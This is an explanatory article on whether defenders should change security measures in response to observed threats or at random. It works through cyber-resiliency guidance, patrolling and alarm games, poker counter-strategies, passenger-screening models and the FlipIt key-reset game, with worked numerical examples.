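# Triggering defensive changes from observed threats or making them at random

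## What sets off a defensive change

A defensive change is an alteration that a defender makes to a system's protections while the system is in use. On a computer network, it might mean replacing encryption keys, moving a service to another machine or asking users for more proof of who they are. Every such change costs money or annoys users, so somebody has to decide what sets one off. One policy is to wait for evidence of danger before acting. Another is to choose the timing or form of the change at random, whether or not anyone has seen anything wrong. The same choice comes up in guarding buildings and, more recently, in guarding AI models that the public can query.

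A company that runs a file server can change the network address where staff reach it, the secret keys that programs use to identify themselves to it, and the rules for who may open which files.

Under triggered response, the company changes its defences only when an indicator appears. An indicator is an observation suggesting that an attacker, the system or its use has changed in a way that alters risk. For example, if an account that usually opens thirty files a day opens four thousand in one night, the company locks it, replaces the keys that the account could reach and demands a second proof of identity from anyone connecting from outside the office. Writers also call this policy risk-adaptive, reactive or event-driven defence.

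A randomised change needs no such observation. Every hour the company's software draws a random number. On some draws it moves the server to a new address, on others it issues new keys, and on a few it wipes the server and rebuilds it from a clean copy. An intruder who stole a key last week loses the use of it the next time the software issues new keys, even if the theft raised no alarm and nobody at the company knows about it.

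Many organisations rely on neither observed threats nor chance and instead make scheduled changes, such as replacing their keys at two in the morning on the first Sunday of each month. A company can also use a combined policy, for example by running the hourly draw while still locking the account that opened four thousand files.

A company that changes its defenses only in response to observed threats disrupts its staff only when it has a reason to. But it cannot respond to unknown threats, meaning attacks for which it has no working indicator. Changes made at random may happen to spoil one of these attacks, even if the company never detects it.

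### The MITRE principle and its NIST successor

The distinction in this form comes from Bodeau and Graubart (2017), in *Cyber Resiliency Design Principles*, a technical report for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Cyber resiliency is their name for a system's ability to keep working through an attack and recover from it, on the assumption that some attackers will get in. One of their fourteen structural principles tells engineers to manage resources "(risk-) adaptively", and under it they list four families of response:

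- Changing how often planned changes occur. The company might go from monthly to daily key replacement, or switch operating systems or reconfigure its internal routers more often than it had planned.
- Tightening restrictions, for instance by making users prove their identity again in the middle of a session, asking remote users for two-factor authentication (a password plus something else, such as a code from a phone), or requiring two people to approve certain actions.
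- Reallocating processing, storage or communications, so that under attack the system slows down by degrees and does not fail all at once.
- Discarding or isolating suspect elements: ending a service, locking out an account, putting a process in quarantine, or diverting an intruder's traffic to a decoy.

The choice among these is risk-adaptive only if it rests on situational awareness, meaning the defender's current picture of the system, the threats to it and what depends on it. Bodeau and Graubart name three kinds of indicator that should prompt a response: changes in the adversary, changes in the elements of the system, and changes in patterns of use. On the file server, the adversary has changed if a criminal group starts to exploit the software the server runs. The system has changed if a scan finds that someone has switched off its logging. The use has changed if the legal department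 starts keeping merger papers there. A break-in would then do far more damage, so a defender can have good grounds for a triggered response before any attack begins.

Bodeau and Graubart state the alternative to responding to observed threats in one sentence: "strategies can be applied unpredictably, to address unknown risks." They do not develop it at that point, but their advice on short-lived components provides a mechanism. If malicious software has taken over a running service, shutting down and deleting the service removes the malicious software too. A defender can do this on suspicion or at deliberately unpredictable times, and it works equally well either way because it does not require anyone to have diagnosed the infection.

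Four years later, *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), brought the principle to a wider audience by repeating the passage almost word for word. It says the choice of strategy "should be" based on situational awareness, where MITRE wrote "needs to be", and lists the same three kinds of indicator. The sentence about unpredictability is unchanged except for a missing comma. This is a weaker endorsement than it appears, because Bodeau and Graubart are two of the guide's five authors. Neither document supports the claim about unpredictability with an experiment, a model or a citation. The claim is a reasonable engineering judgement, but a defender can't use it to estimate how much protection unpredictable changes provide.

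What the NIST guide adds is a set of definitions. Adaptive response means to "implement agile courses of action to manage risks", and its stated purpose is a timely and appropriate reaction to attacks and other adverse conditions, or to indicators of them. Ross and colleagues divide it into changing how the system can use a resource, changing how much of a resource a task gets, and changing how the defender uses protective mechanisms as threats and operations change. Unpredictability is a separate technique, with two branches:

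- Temporal unpredictability is to "change behavior or state at times that are determined randomly or by complex functions." A system might ask users to log in again at random intervals, or staff might carry out routine tasks at different hours of the day.
- Contextual unpredictability concerns the way in which behaviour or state changes, again settled at random or by a complex function. The guide's examples include rotating staff between roles and hopping at random between radio channels.

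Ross and colleagues also chart how the techniques affect one another. Adaptive response depends on monitoring and will be ineffective without it, whereas unpredictability does not depend on monitoring or any other technique in the chart. Adaptive response can use unpredictability, but unpredictability can either support or complicate adaptive response. Unpredictability can also conflict with monitoring, partly because random changes confuse the people who watch the system as well as those who attack it.

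All of this is advice, and organisations can adopt as many or as few of the guide's principles as they like. In August 2025, NIST added a control called Design for Cyber Resiliency to its general catalogue of security controls (NIST, 2025). NIST summarises it as a recommendation to design systems that can survive an attack while keeping their critical functions going. But according to the NIST bulletin on the release, the agency did not change its control baselines, which are the minimum sets of controls from which US federal agencies start, so no baseline requires the new control.

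### Evidence, timing and content

MITRE's sentence sets situational awareness against unpredictability, as if a defender had to pick one. In fact they belong to different questions. A defender has to settle whether a change waits for evidence, whether an attacker can foresee its timing, and whether an attacker can foresee its content, and an answer to any one of these leaves the other two open. Five policies for the file server make the point:

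| Policy | Waits for evidence? | Attacker can foresee the timing? | Attacker can foresee the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the next address on a fixed list every Sunday at 2 a.m. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Move every Sunday at 2 a.m. to an address drawn by lot | No | Yes | No |
| Rebuild from a clean copy at an hour drawn by lot | No | No | Yes |
| Lock an account after five wrong passwords | Yes | Yes, if the attacker knows the rule | Yes |
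| After an alarm, wait a random time, then draw lots between locking the account and diverting it to a decoy | Yes | No | No |

The fixed Sunday move is neither triggered nor random. An attacker who watches the server for a month or two can learn the pattern and plan around it. The move still helps against unknown threats, because it happens whether or not anyone has noticed an intruder, and an intruder who relied on the old address has to find the server again. A change can therefore affect an undetected attack, even if the change is predictable, as long as it doesn't depend on evidence of a threat. Unpredictability stops the attacker from planning around the change. MITRE's sentence attributes both effects to unpredictability.

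A change counts as randomised if either its timing or its content is chosen at random, provided it does not wait for an indicator. The Sunday move to a random address therefore counts, even though everyone knows when it will happen. The benefit of randomising only one of the two depends on the attack. A random address hinders an attacker who needs to know the server's next address in advance, but not one who needs only six days without a change.

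The password lockout, by contrast, rests on evidence and is perfectly predictable. An attacker who knows the rule can stop at four guesses, or deliberately make five to lock a colleague out at a chosen moment. Randomising the response makes both tricks somewhat less effective. Bodeau and Graubart also observe that when a system's response times vary unpredictably, an attacker cannot easily tell whether odd behaviour means that the defender has noticed the attack. If the response is always prompt and uniform, the attacker can tell which action triggered the lockout.

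A defender can also combine evidence and chance by using indicators to set the odds of a random change. The file server might run its draw once an hour normally and once a minute after a warning. This applies MITRE's first family of response, changing the frequency of planned changes, to changes that were already random.

Two terms blur these distinctions. The first is NIST's phrase "or by complex functions". A timetable computed from a secret formula looks random from outside, but an attacker who steals the formula can work out every future change, which would be impossible if the changes were truly random. In practice, most computers generate random numbers from a formula and a secret starting value, so a defender who relies on chance also has to keep that value secret. The second term is "moving target defence", the usual name for repeatedly changing a system's configuration so that what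 an attacker has learned goes out of date. It doesn't specify what triggers the changes. Bodeau and Graubart suggest that engineers ask this about any resource that moves, and they offer suspicious behaviour, heavy load and randomisation as possible answers. They list fixed intervals, chance and triggering events as options for timing checks on whether data or software has been tampered with.

### Missed detections, false alarms and attackers who adapt

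A triggered response can be only as good as the indicator behind it. Every indicator has a missed-detection rate, the share of real attacks that raise no alarm, and a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events that raise one. Defenders can usually lower one rate by moving a threshold, but this raises the other. If the company flags any account that opens a hundred files in a night instead of waiting for four thousand, it will catch more thieves but also lock out more accountants at the end of the financial year.

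Harmless events vastly outnumber attacks on most systems, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the server handles ten thousand log-ins a day, of which two are hostile, and the alarm has a false-alarm rate of one per cent and a missed-detection rate of ten per cent. It will go off about a hundred times a day for harmless log-ins and once or twice for a real attack. If every alarm locks an account, roughly a hundred innocent people will lose access each day. The company will soon raise the alarm's threshold, which will also raise the missed-detection rate.

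Some attacks raise no alarm at any threshold. Ross and colleagues ask engineers to assume that attackers can control parts of a system unnoticed for long periods, and that some compromises are never discovered. The data behind an indicator can also be false. Bodeau and Graubart note that components may misreport their own health by design, as Volkswagen's diesel engines did, or because an attacker has corrupted them, as happened with the Stuxnet malware. Even when an indicator is accurate, someone or something has to notice the event, decide what it means and make the change, while the intruder keeps working. Bodeau and Graubart therefore propose that organisations measure the minimum and average delay between a triggering event and the change that follows it.

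An alarm's error rates can change because many attackers study the defence and adapt their methods to it. The NIST guide includes this in its definition of the advanced persistent threat, a skilled and well-funded adversary who returns to the same target over a long period and adapts to the defender's resistance. Suppose an alarm missed five per cent of last year's attacks, and all the misses involved one technique. If attackers work out which one, they will use it every time, and the missed-detection rate will climb towards a hundred per cent even though the alarm hasn't changed. Where a system sets its thresholds from past behaviour, an attacker can also shift those thresholds by changing the behaviour gradually. Bodeau and Graubart want engineers to ask how quickly an adversary could do this. On the file server, an intruder might open forty files on Monday and fifty on Tuesday, and reach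 four thousand some weeks later without any night's activity looking suspicious.

Random changes are harder for an attacker to study in this way. He can know exactly how the random choice is made, including the odds, and still not know when the next change will come. Suppose an intruder needs eight undisturbed hours on the file server to copy what he wants, and that a rebuild from the clean copy removes his access. If the company rebuilds exactly every ten hours, an intruder who knows the timetable can break in just after a rebuild and succeed every time. If the company instead decides at random each hour, with a one-in-ten chance of a rebuild, it rebuilds equally often on average, but the intruder has to get through eight hourly decisions without a rebuild. His chance of doing so is about 43 per cent, whenever he starts.

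The fixed ten-hour interval does better than random timing against an intruder who does not know the timetable and breaks in at an arbitrary moment, since only one such moment in five leaves him eight clear hours. Random timing is useful against attackers who have learned the timetable. Also, the 43 per cent success rate is for a single attempt. An intruder who can break in again after each rebuild has about an 82 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

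The protection also depends on conditions that a defender can easily fail to meet. The randomly chosen value must stay hidden long enough to matter. If an attacker can find the server's new address with a ten-second scan, choosing it at random gains the company only ten seconds. The copy from which the company rebuilds must be clean, and someone must check it, because a compromised copy restores the intruder's access with each rebuild. The change must also affect something the attack relies on. Replacing keys, however often and randomly, stops an attacker who relies on stolen ones but not one who uses a flaw in the server's software to get in without a key.

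## Mathematical models of where to defend

A defender with more targets than guards has to decide where to put the guards as well as when to act. Suppose there are ten equally valuable targets, one guard and one attacker, who will strike once. If the guard patrols at random and is equally likely to be at any target when the attack comes, she stops it with probability 0.1. If she instead waits for an alarm with a missed-detection rate of m, and arrives in time with probability 0.8 once it rings, she stops the attack with probability 0.8(1 − m). Waiting therefore stops more attacks than a random patrol whenever m is below 0.875, which includes an alarm that misses six attacks in seven.

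The large advantage of triggered response here depends on the misses falling evenly across the targets. Suppose the alarm catches every attack on nine of the targets but none on the tenth, where a pillar blocks the camera. Its average miss rate is only 0.1. The waiting guard stops 72 per cent of attacks if the attacker picks a target without knowing about the pillar, but none if the attacker knows about it. Against an adaptive attacker, waiting therefore beats a random patrol only if m is below 0.875 at all ten targets, regardless of the average.

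The guard can also do both. If she chooses her waiting place at random and answers alarms from there, she stops 82 per cent of attacks on the nine covered targets (one time in ten she is already there, and otherwise she arrives in time 80 per cent of the time) and 10 per cent of attacks on the uncovered one. At every target, this combined policy does at least as well as either of the others. If she knows about the pillar, she should wait next to it instead of choosing at random. Random choice is useful only for a gap she doesn't know about, which is the role Bodeau and Graubart gave it. Even then it helps little, because an attacker who has found the pillar still succeeds nine times in ten.

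### Patrolling with an alarm

These calculations assume that the attacker can't see the guard, that the guard can reach every target equally easily, and that the alarm gives the exact location of the attack. *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti, 2017) drops all three assumptions. Its model is a patrolling game, related to the models that agencies have used to schedule guards at airports and on transit systems.

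The site is a graph, a set of points joined by edges, and each edge takes a known number of turns to cross. Some points are targets, each with a value between 0 and 1 and an attack duration, the number of turns an attacker needs to succeed there. One guard moves along the edges. The attacker knows her policy, including any probabilities she uses, and sees where she is at every turn. He can wait as long as he likes before attacking one target. If the guard reaches that target before he finishes, she scores 1 and he scores 0. Otherwise he scores the target's value and she scores 1 minus that value.

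An attack sets off one of several alarm signals, with known probabilities that depend on the target. Several targets can share a signal, so the guard may learn that the attack is in the east wing but not in which room. In the basic version, the alarm never misses an attack and never rings without one.

Even when a signal triggers the guard's response, she needs to choose her route at random. Suppose the signal narrows the attack down to two equally valuable rooms, and she can reach only one in time. If she always runs to the same room, the attacker will choose the other, but if she tosses a coin, she stops half of the attacks. In larger cases, she lists the routes that would get her to each target before an attack there could finish, then sets the odds of taking each route to make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. Setting the odds is routine once she has the list. Compiling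 the list is harder, and on the hardest maps the exact method could handle only about 16 targets.

Every point on the map therefore has a score, V, which is what the guard can expect if the alarm rings while she is there and the attacker has picked the worst target for her. Basilico and colleagues prove that with a perfect alarm she can do no better than stand at the point with the highest V and wait. Once the alarm rings, only her current position matters. If she moves around, the attacker can watch and strike when she reaches the point with the lowest V on her round, so the whole round is worth only as much as that point. Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti (2016) point out in *Multi-resource defensive strategies for patrolling games with alarm systems* that the same argument holds for several guards.

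This result depends on the attacker being able to watch the guard. Suppose two equally valuable rooms are so far apart that a guard in one can never reach the other in time. An attacker who can see her will always rob the other room, and neither patrolling nor a perfect alarm will stop him. If he can't see her, she can pick a room at random and catch him half the time. Hiding the guard's position would therefore help more here than improving the alarm.

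### When the alarm misses attacks

Real alarms miss things, so Basilico and colleagues also ask how many misses the waiting policy can survive. Write V₁ for the score of the best point and V₂ for the score of the second best. With a miss rate of m, waiting at the best point earns at least (1 − m)V₁, even if every missed attack is a total loss. A guard who moves between points can't expect more than V₂, because the attacker will strike when she is at the second-best point or somewhere worse. (Misses don't raise that ceiling, since a guard who hears an alarm could always ignore it and carry on with her round.) Waiting is therefore the best policy whenever

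(1 − m)V₁ > V₂, or equivalently m < 1 − V₂/V₁.

On one of their example maps, V₁ is 1 and V₂ is 0.5, so waiting is best for miss rates up to 0.5. Their other example seems to contain an error, because the printed values imply a limit of 0.75 but the text gives 0.25. The two limits would match if the 0.75 printed as the attacker's score were the guard's.

The more realistic case is Expo 2015, the world's fair in Milan, which drew about 100,000 visits a day. Basilico and colleagues modelled the site as a graph with about 170 targets, about 130 at pavilion entrances and nearby areas of interest and about 35 on the main roads. They set each target's value by its likely crowds. Attacks took an average of between 5 and 7.5 minutes, depending on how easily an attacker could slip away. A guard needed about 7.5 minutes to cross the 1.5 kilometres between the farthest targets. The fair had about 700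 guards, but the researchers assigned the whole site to one guard to give the algorithms a hard test. The guard's best waiting place was near the middle, and waiting there remained the best policy at miss rates of at least about 30 per cent.

The 30 per cent figure must refer to false negatives, or missed attacks, because the model contains no false alarms. The introduction to the preprint, Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti (2015), *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals*, attributes it to false positives, but the preprint's case study refers to false negatives, as do both the introduction and the case study in the 2017 version. The result is that waiting tolerates 30 per cent missed attacks on this map, with values and durations that the researchers estimated by rule of thumb. It is not evidence that a guard could tolerate 30 per cent false alarms.

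The condition compares the best waiting place with the next best, and it offers no guarantee when the two are equally good. *A Security Game Combining Patrolling and Alarm–Triggered Responses*, a 2016 conference paper by Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti, states that on some maps waiting stops being optimal even at small miss rates, and that it can be arbitrarily worse than patrolling. The paper prints no proofs, but a building with two equally valuable rooms shows both. If the rooms are a minute apart and each takes three minutes to rob, a guard who walks back and forth is in each room every two minutes and catches every thief without an alarm. A guard who stays in one room catches a thief in the other only if the alarm rings, which it does with probability 1 − m, where m is the miss rate. She does slightly worse than the walking guard at a miss rate of 1 per cent and a hundred times worse at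 99 per cent, and the ratio grows without limit as m approaches 1.

In the multi-guard paper, the same researchers conclude that waiting is best when the miss rate is small, and that patrolling combined with responding is best when it is large. This is a fair rule of thumb for maps where one place is clearly the best to wait, but in the two-room building, waiting is not the best strategy at any miss rate above zero.

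The guard who walks between the two rooms does better by following a schedule than by waiting for the alarm or moving at random. Learning her schedule would not help a robber, because she never leaves either room for as long as a robbery takes.

Randomizing can even make a patrol less effective. Suppose three rooms are in a row, each a minute from the next, and a robbery takes five minutes. A guard who walks back and forth between the ends returns to each end room every four minutes and catches every thief. Now suppose she tosses a coin each time she reaches the middle room to decide which end to visit next, regardless of where she has just been. A thief who strikes an end room as she leaves it escapes if the coin sends her to the other end twice in a row, which happens a quarter of the time. Basilico and colleagues state the general result, again without a printed proof, that patrols that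 depend only on the guard's current position can be arbitrarily worse than patrols with memory.

Randomness becomes necessary when there are too many targets for a fixed schedule to protect. If the row had ten rooms and a robbery still took five minutes, any fixed round would leave some room unguarded long enough to be robbed, and a thief who knew the round would rob that room every time.

In their 2016 paper, Basilico and colleagues tested a policy that combines a timetable with a response to alarms. The guard walks a fixed loop, returning to each target on it before an attack there could finish, and leaves the loop when an alarm rings. Over 50 computer-generated maps with 20 targets each, their best search method found policies that beat waiting by up to about 10 per cent on sparsely connected maps and 35 per cent on densely connected ones. The gain shrank towards nothing as the miss rate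 approached zero. A simpler method, which tried the most valuable targets first, very rarely beat waiting, although the researchers say that people often use that principle in practice. With 40 or more targets, no method found an improvement over waiting within an hour of computing, so the defender of a large site may be unable to find a better policy even if one exists.

Three gaps limit how far these results apply to a real alarm. The 2016 model gives every target the same miss rate, so it can't represent the pillar in the ten-target example. The Expo figure also applies only to an alarm that is equally likely to miss an attack wherever the attacker strikes.

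Basilico and colleagues also omit false alarms from the model in their 2017 paper. They leave them to future work and suggest that a guard might respond to each alarm only with a certain probability. They cite an earlier study of alarms with a separate sensor on each target, in which allowing false alarms made the problem computationally intractable.

The last assumption is that the attacker strikes only once. *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (De Nittis and Gatti, 2018) instead lets him use several accomplices, as in the Paris attacks of November 2015. One accomplice can then attack a minor target to draw the guard away from a major one. Every alarm in this model is genuine, and the attacker exploits the guard's prompt response. The paper shows that overestimating or underestimating the number of accomplices by one can leave the guard with an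 arbitrarily small fraction of what she would have achieved with a correct guess. When she has no idea of the number, choosing her strategy at random guarantees her twice as large a fraction of what she would have achieved had she known it as any fixed rule can.

### How far to trust a model of the attacker

Besides alarms, which report attacks in progress, a defender may have beliefs about the attacker's habits, from past incidents or an informant, and can use them to decide where to post guards. Suppose an informant in the ten-target example names target three. A guard who stands there all day will stop the attack if the tip is right and miss it if the attacker goes anywhere else. If she ignores the tip and patrols at random, she stops 10 per cent of attacks whether or not the tip is right.

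Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, developed a way to choose between such extremes. They were building poker programs, but the method applies to any contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It starts from two familiar strategies. One is the best response to a model of the opponent, which wins as much as possible if the model is right. The other comes from a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In this kind of contest, a player who keeps to the equilibrium strategy is guaranteed a certain minimum whatever the opponent does.

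Their compromise, the restricted Nash response, alters the game so that a hidden draw before each hand decides what the opponent may do. With probability p, the opponent must follow the model. Otherwise, the opponent may play anything, including whatever hurts the player most. The player computes an equilibrium of the altered game and uses the resulting strategy in the real one. This is the ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and the best response to the model when p is 1. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, a 2025 paper on using the method in very large games, describes the altered game as two copies of the original behind a chance move that only the opponent sees.

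Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same worst-case loss does better against the model than the restricted response. Suppose a rival strategy did better against the model and was no riskier. When the opponent is free to play anything, it makes the worst possible choice for the restricted response, so the rival would do at least as well there. The rival would then do better overall in the altered game, which is impossible because the restricted response is by construction the best strategy in that game. The defender can therefore decide how much to risk, adjust p until the worst-case loss matches, and know that the gain against the model is as large as that risk allows.

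They tested this in two-player Texas Hold'em, measuring winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. For scale, a player who always folds loses 750. They computed best responses to seven programs from records of their play, and restricted responses with p set so that the worst-case loss came to about 100. One of the programs, A60, was a failed experiment with glaring weaknesses. This is how three strategies fared against it and against the other programs in the tournament (the second column is an average worked out from the published results):

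| Strategy | Winnings against A60 | Average winnings against the other seven opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium, no model of the opponent | 93 | 51 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | 7 |
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −472 |

The best response loses heavily against anyone but A60. The restricted response wins about three quarters less against A60 but roughly breaks even against the rest. Which to use depends on how likely the opponent is to be A60. If the other seven opponents are equally likely, the table implies that a player should ignore the model when the probability of facing A60 is below about 8 per cent, use the restricted response between 8 and 23 per cent, and use the best response above that. Hedging is therefore not always better than ignoring the information. Averaged over all eight opponents, only four of the seven restricted responses beat the near-equilibrium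 strategy.

Another test was closer to a defender's situation. Johanson and colleagues gave a program four counter-strategies and let it learn during each match which one worked. They then set it against two programs from outside their collection, for which it had no model. It won more than the near-equilibrium strategy when its counter-strategies were restricted responses, but did badly when they were best responses. The restricted responses exploited weaknesses that many poker programs share.

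In poker, a small sacrifice of winnings against the modelled opponent removes most of the risk from the others, but this isn't true of every system. In the ten-target example, raising protection by one percentage point at each of the other nine targets always lowers it by nine points at target three. A guard who spends 55 per cent of her time at target three stops 55 per cent of attacks if the tip is good and 5 per cent if the attacker goes elsewhere. Under this method, she therefore stands at target three all the time if p is above 0.1 and otherwise ignores the tip. A defender should work out the trade-off for the particular system before assuming that hedging will sacrifice little protection against the expected attack.

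The value of p can also change as evidence comes in. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) presents a procedure that adds the opponent's visible actions to a running count after each hand, rebuilds its model from the counts and schedules its restricted responses according to confidence in that model. This makes trust in the model a kind of triggered response, with a familiar weakness. An opponent who knows about the counting could play misleadingly while the stakes are low.

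### Screening the same people repeatedly

Airport screeners face a related problem. They have some idea of who is more likely to be dangerous, but they can search only a few people thoroughly. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) showed that searching people in proportion to the suspicion they attract is wasteful, even if the suspicions are perfectly accurate.

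Suppose exactly one of N people is guilty, and person j is guilty with probability pⱼ. A screener searches people one at a time, choosing person j with probability qⱼ each time. She keeps no record of whom she has searched, and a search always exposes the guilty person. If person j is guilty, the screener needs 1/qⱼ searches on average. Her overall average is therefore the sum of pⱼ/qⱼ over all N people.

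She wants to choose the qⱼ, which must add up to 1, to minimize this sum. At the minimum, moving a small amount of probability from one person to another can't reduce the sum, so the rate at which it falls as qⱼ rises, pⱼ/qⱼ², must be the same for everyone. This means qⱼ must be proportional to the square root of pⱼ. Somebody who is a hundred times as suspicious as somebody else should be searched ten times as often. The average number of searches is then the square of the sum of all the √pⱼ.

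Proportional screening sets qⱼ equal to pⱼ, so every term in the sum is 1 and the total is N. Uniform screening sets every qⱼ to 1/N, and the total is again N. Screening in proportion to accurate suspicions therefore gains nothing over ignoring them. *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening* (Schneier, 2009) quotes Press's explanation that strong profiling "keeps retesting the same innocent individuals".

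Take one prime suspect with probability 0.5 and a hundred other people with probability 0.005 each. The square-root rule gives the suspect one search in 11 and each of the others one in 110. The average numbers of searches are:

| Rule | If the prime suspect is guilty | If one of the hundred is guilty | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| Proportional | 2 | 200 | 101 |
| Square root | 11 | 110 | 60.5 |

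The square-root rule saves 40 per cent of the searches, but only for a screener who keeps no record of whom she has searched. If she could cross people off a list, she would search the prime suspect first and then everyone else, which takes about 26 searches on average and saves more than the rule does. A list doesn't help if someone who was harmless yesterday may be carrying a weapon today, or if a computer that was clean at the last scan may since have been compromised. The square-root rule applies in such cases because every search has to start afresh.

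The middle column assumes that the attacking group can choose whom to send, and so sends one of the hundred instead of the prime suspect. Proportional screening then takes 200 searches to find the culprit, nearly twice as many as uniform screening. The square-root rule takes 110, only nine more than uniform. It therefore works reasonably well against such a group too, although Press derived it for fixed probabilities, not for an attacker who picks the least suspicious recruit.

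### Probing a profiling system

In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) described how a group could find that recruit. They examined the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which US airlines used to select passengers for extra checks. CAPS scored passengers by comparing their data with a secret profile, then flagged the highest-scoring 3 to 8 per cent on each flight. It also flagged a few people at random.

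Although the profile was secret, passengers could tell when staff had singled them out, because staff unpacked their bags or sent them to a separate line. A group could therefore send its members on ordinary flights, carrying nothing illegal, and note who got through without extra attention. After a few repetitions, it would know which members didn't fit the profile and could give one of them the weapon.

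Suppose an airport can search 8 per cent of its passengers thoroughly. If it picks them all at random, every attacker faces an 8 per cent chance of a search. If it picks 6 per cent by profile and 2 per cent at random, a group member whom the profile did not flag on earlier trips faces only a 2 per cent chance. Chakrabarti and Strauss concluded that any system of this kind is less secure than random selection.

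*How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (Martonosi and Barnett, 2006) identifies the assumptions behind that conclusion. The group must have an unlimited supply of members. The system must score them independently, so that the authorities learn nothing about a sixth member from flagging the first five. Each member's score must stay the same between the test flight and the attack. Finally, the group must not learn anything from its tests that persuades it to give up.

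To examine the last of these, they imagine a lone attacker who attacks only if his chance of success is at least 25 per cent. The profile flags him with probability 0.6. A thorough search catches him 85 per cent of the time and the ordinary check 20 per cent of the time, and there are no random searches. If he attacks without a test flight, he succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 41 per cent. If he takes a test flight first and the profile flags him, he knows that his chance is only 15 per cent and gives up. If it doesn't flag him, he attacks and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The opportunity to probe therefore lowers his overall chance of success to 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 per cent.

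The example is correct, but its result depends on the attacker's threshold and the size of his group. An attacker who insists on a 50 per cent chance of success would stay at home without a test flight, because his chance would be only 41 per cent. With a test flight, he attacks whenever he tests clean, and the chance of a successful attack rises from zero to 32 per cent. If the original attacker has one accomplice whom the system scores independently, the chance that at least one of them tests clean is 64 per cent, and the pair's overall chance of success is 51 per cent. For a group of five such members, the overall chance of success is 74 per cent. On these figures, probing can discourage a lone attacker or a group whose members all look alike to the system, but it helps almost anybody else.

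Chakrabarti and Strauss overreach in arguing that profiling does more harm than good. If Martonosi and Barnett's detection rates are applied to their 8 per cent airport, and deterrence is left aside, an attacker succeeds about 75 per cent of the time under purely random selection. Under the mixed system, an attacker who has probed without being flagged succeeds about 79 per cent of the time, and one who hasn't probed succeeds about 40 per cent of the time. Profiling therefore raises the success rate by 4 percentage points for attackers who probe successfully and lowers it by 34 for those who don't probe. It does worse than random selection overall only if more than about nine attackers in ten probe successfully.

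The 0.6 figure is generous, however. According to Martonosi and Barnett, the system flagged six of the nineteen hijackers of 11 September 2001. At that rate, the break-even point falls to about four in five. Organised groups might well reach it, since the hijackers had made trial runs.

Probing works because people can tell when they have been flagged and because the profile does not change. If a defender can act on a suspicion without revealing it, for instance by recording more of what a suspect account does, the attacker learns much less from a test run. Changing the profile between the test and the attack has a similar effect. If the new profile is as likely to flag a member who tested clean as anyone else, the attackers gain nothing from his clean result.

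Martonosi and Barnett suggest worrying less about how people are selected for a thorough search, because everybody goes through the ordinary check, including attackers who have beaten the profile. Their rough guesses are that the profile flags half of all attackers, the ordinary check catches 20 per cent and the thorough search catches 50 per cent, which together would stop 35 per cent of attempts. Making both the ordinary check and the thorough search 5 points better would stop another 5 per cent of attempts. Improving only the thorough search by 5 points would stop another 2.5 per cent, and flagging another 5 per cent of all attackers would stop another 1.5 per cent.

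Deterrence can magnify these gains. If the minimum chance of success that attackers will accept is spread evenly between 25 and 75 per cent, raising the share of attempts stopped from 35 to 40 per cent lowers the chance of a successful attack from 52 to 42 per cent, because some attackers no longer try. Martonosi and Barnett do not recommend a policy on this basis, because no one knows the real values.

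## Mathematical models of when to change

When someone copies a company's secret key, the theft is hard to detect because the original stays in place and still works. If nothing reveals the theft, the company has to decide how often to issue new keys and whether to do so on regular dates.

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this problem as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a key, a password or a server. Either player can take control at any moment, but each move carries a fixed penalty. The defender moves by resetting the resource, for instance with a new password or a clean reinstallation, and the attacker moves by stealing it or breaking in again. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who was in control only by moving. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to password resets and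 key rotation.

Each player's score is

share of time in control − (cost of a move × moves per day),

where the cost is expressed in days of control. If a defender controls a server 60 per cent of the time, resets it every 30 days and considers a reset as costly as 3 days without control, she scores 0.6 − 3/30, or 0.5.

### Regular and random resets

Suppose the defender and the attacker each move once every 30 days on average. The attacker's share of the time depends on how she times her resets and what he can learn about them:

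| Timing of resets | Attacker who gets no feedback | Attacker who learns the time of the last reset whenever he moves |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days, on dates the attacker knows | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Every 30 days, from a secret random starting date | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| At random, with the same chance at every moment | 63% | 63% |

An attacker who knows the reset dates can break in just after each one, as with the file server rebuilt every ten hours. If the starting date is secret and he gets no feedback, his attack falls at an arbitrary point between two resets, so on average he keeps control for half the interval.

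In the last row, the chance of a reset in the next hour is the same however long ago the last one was. Mathematicians call such timing memoryless, or exponential, after the distribution of the gaps. It produces as many resets as the regular schedule but spaces them unevenly. Some come within days of each other, so that the second achieves little, while some gaps last two or three months. The long gaps raise the attacker's share to 63 per cent. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that if neither player gets feedback and both draw their gaps independently from a fixed distribution, a defender with a given average number of resets does best by spacing them evenly from a random starting date.

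The 50 per cent is an average over starting dates. When both players move every 30 days, an unlucky defender's every reset could come just before an attack. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that she occasionally choose a new random starting date, so that good and bad luck even out.

Resetting at regular intervals also fails against an attacker who learns when the last reset happened, because he can predict the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that if the timing is memoryless, meaning the time since the last reset doesn't help predict the next, his best response is to attack at regular intervals or give up, just as if he had learned nothing.

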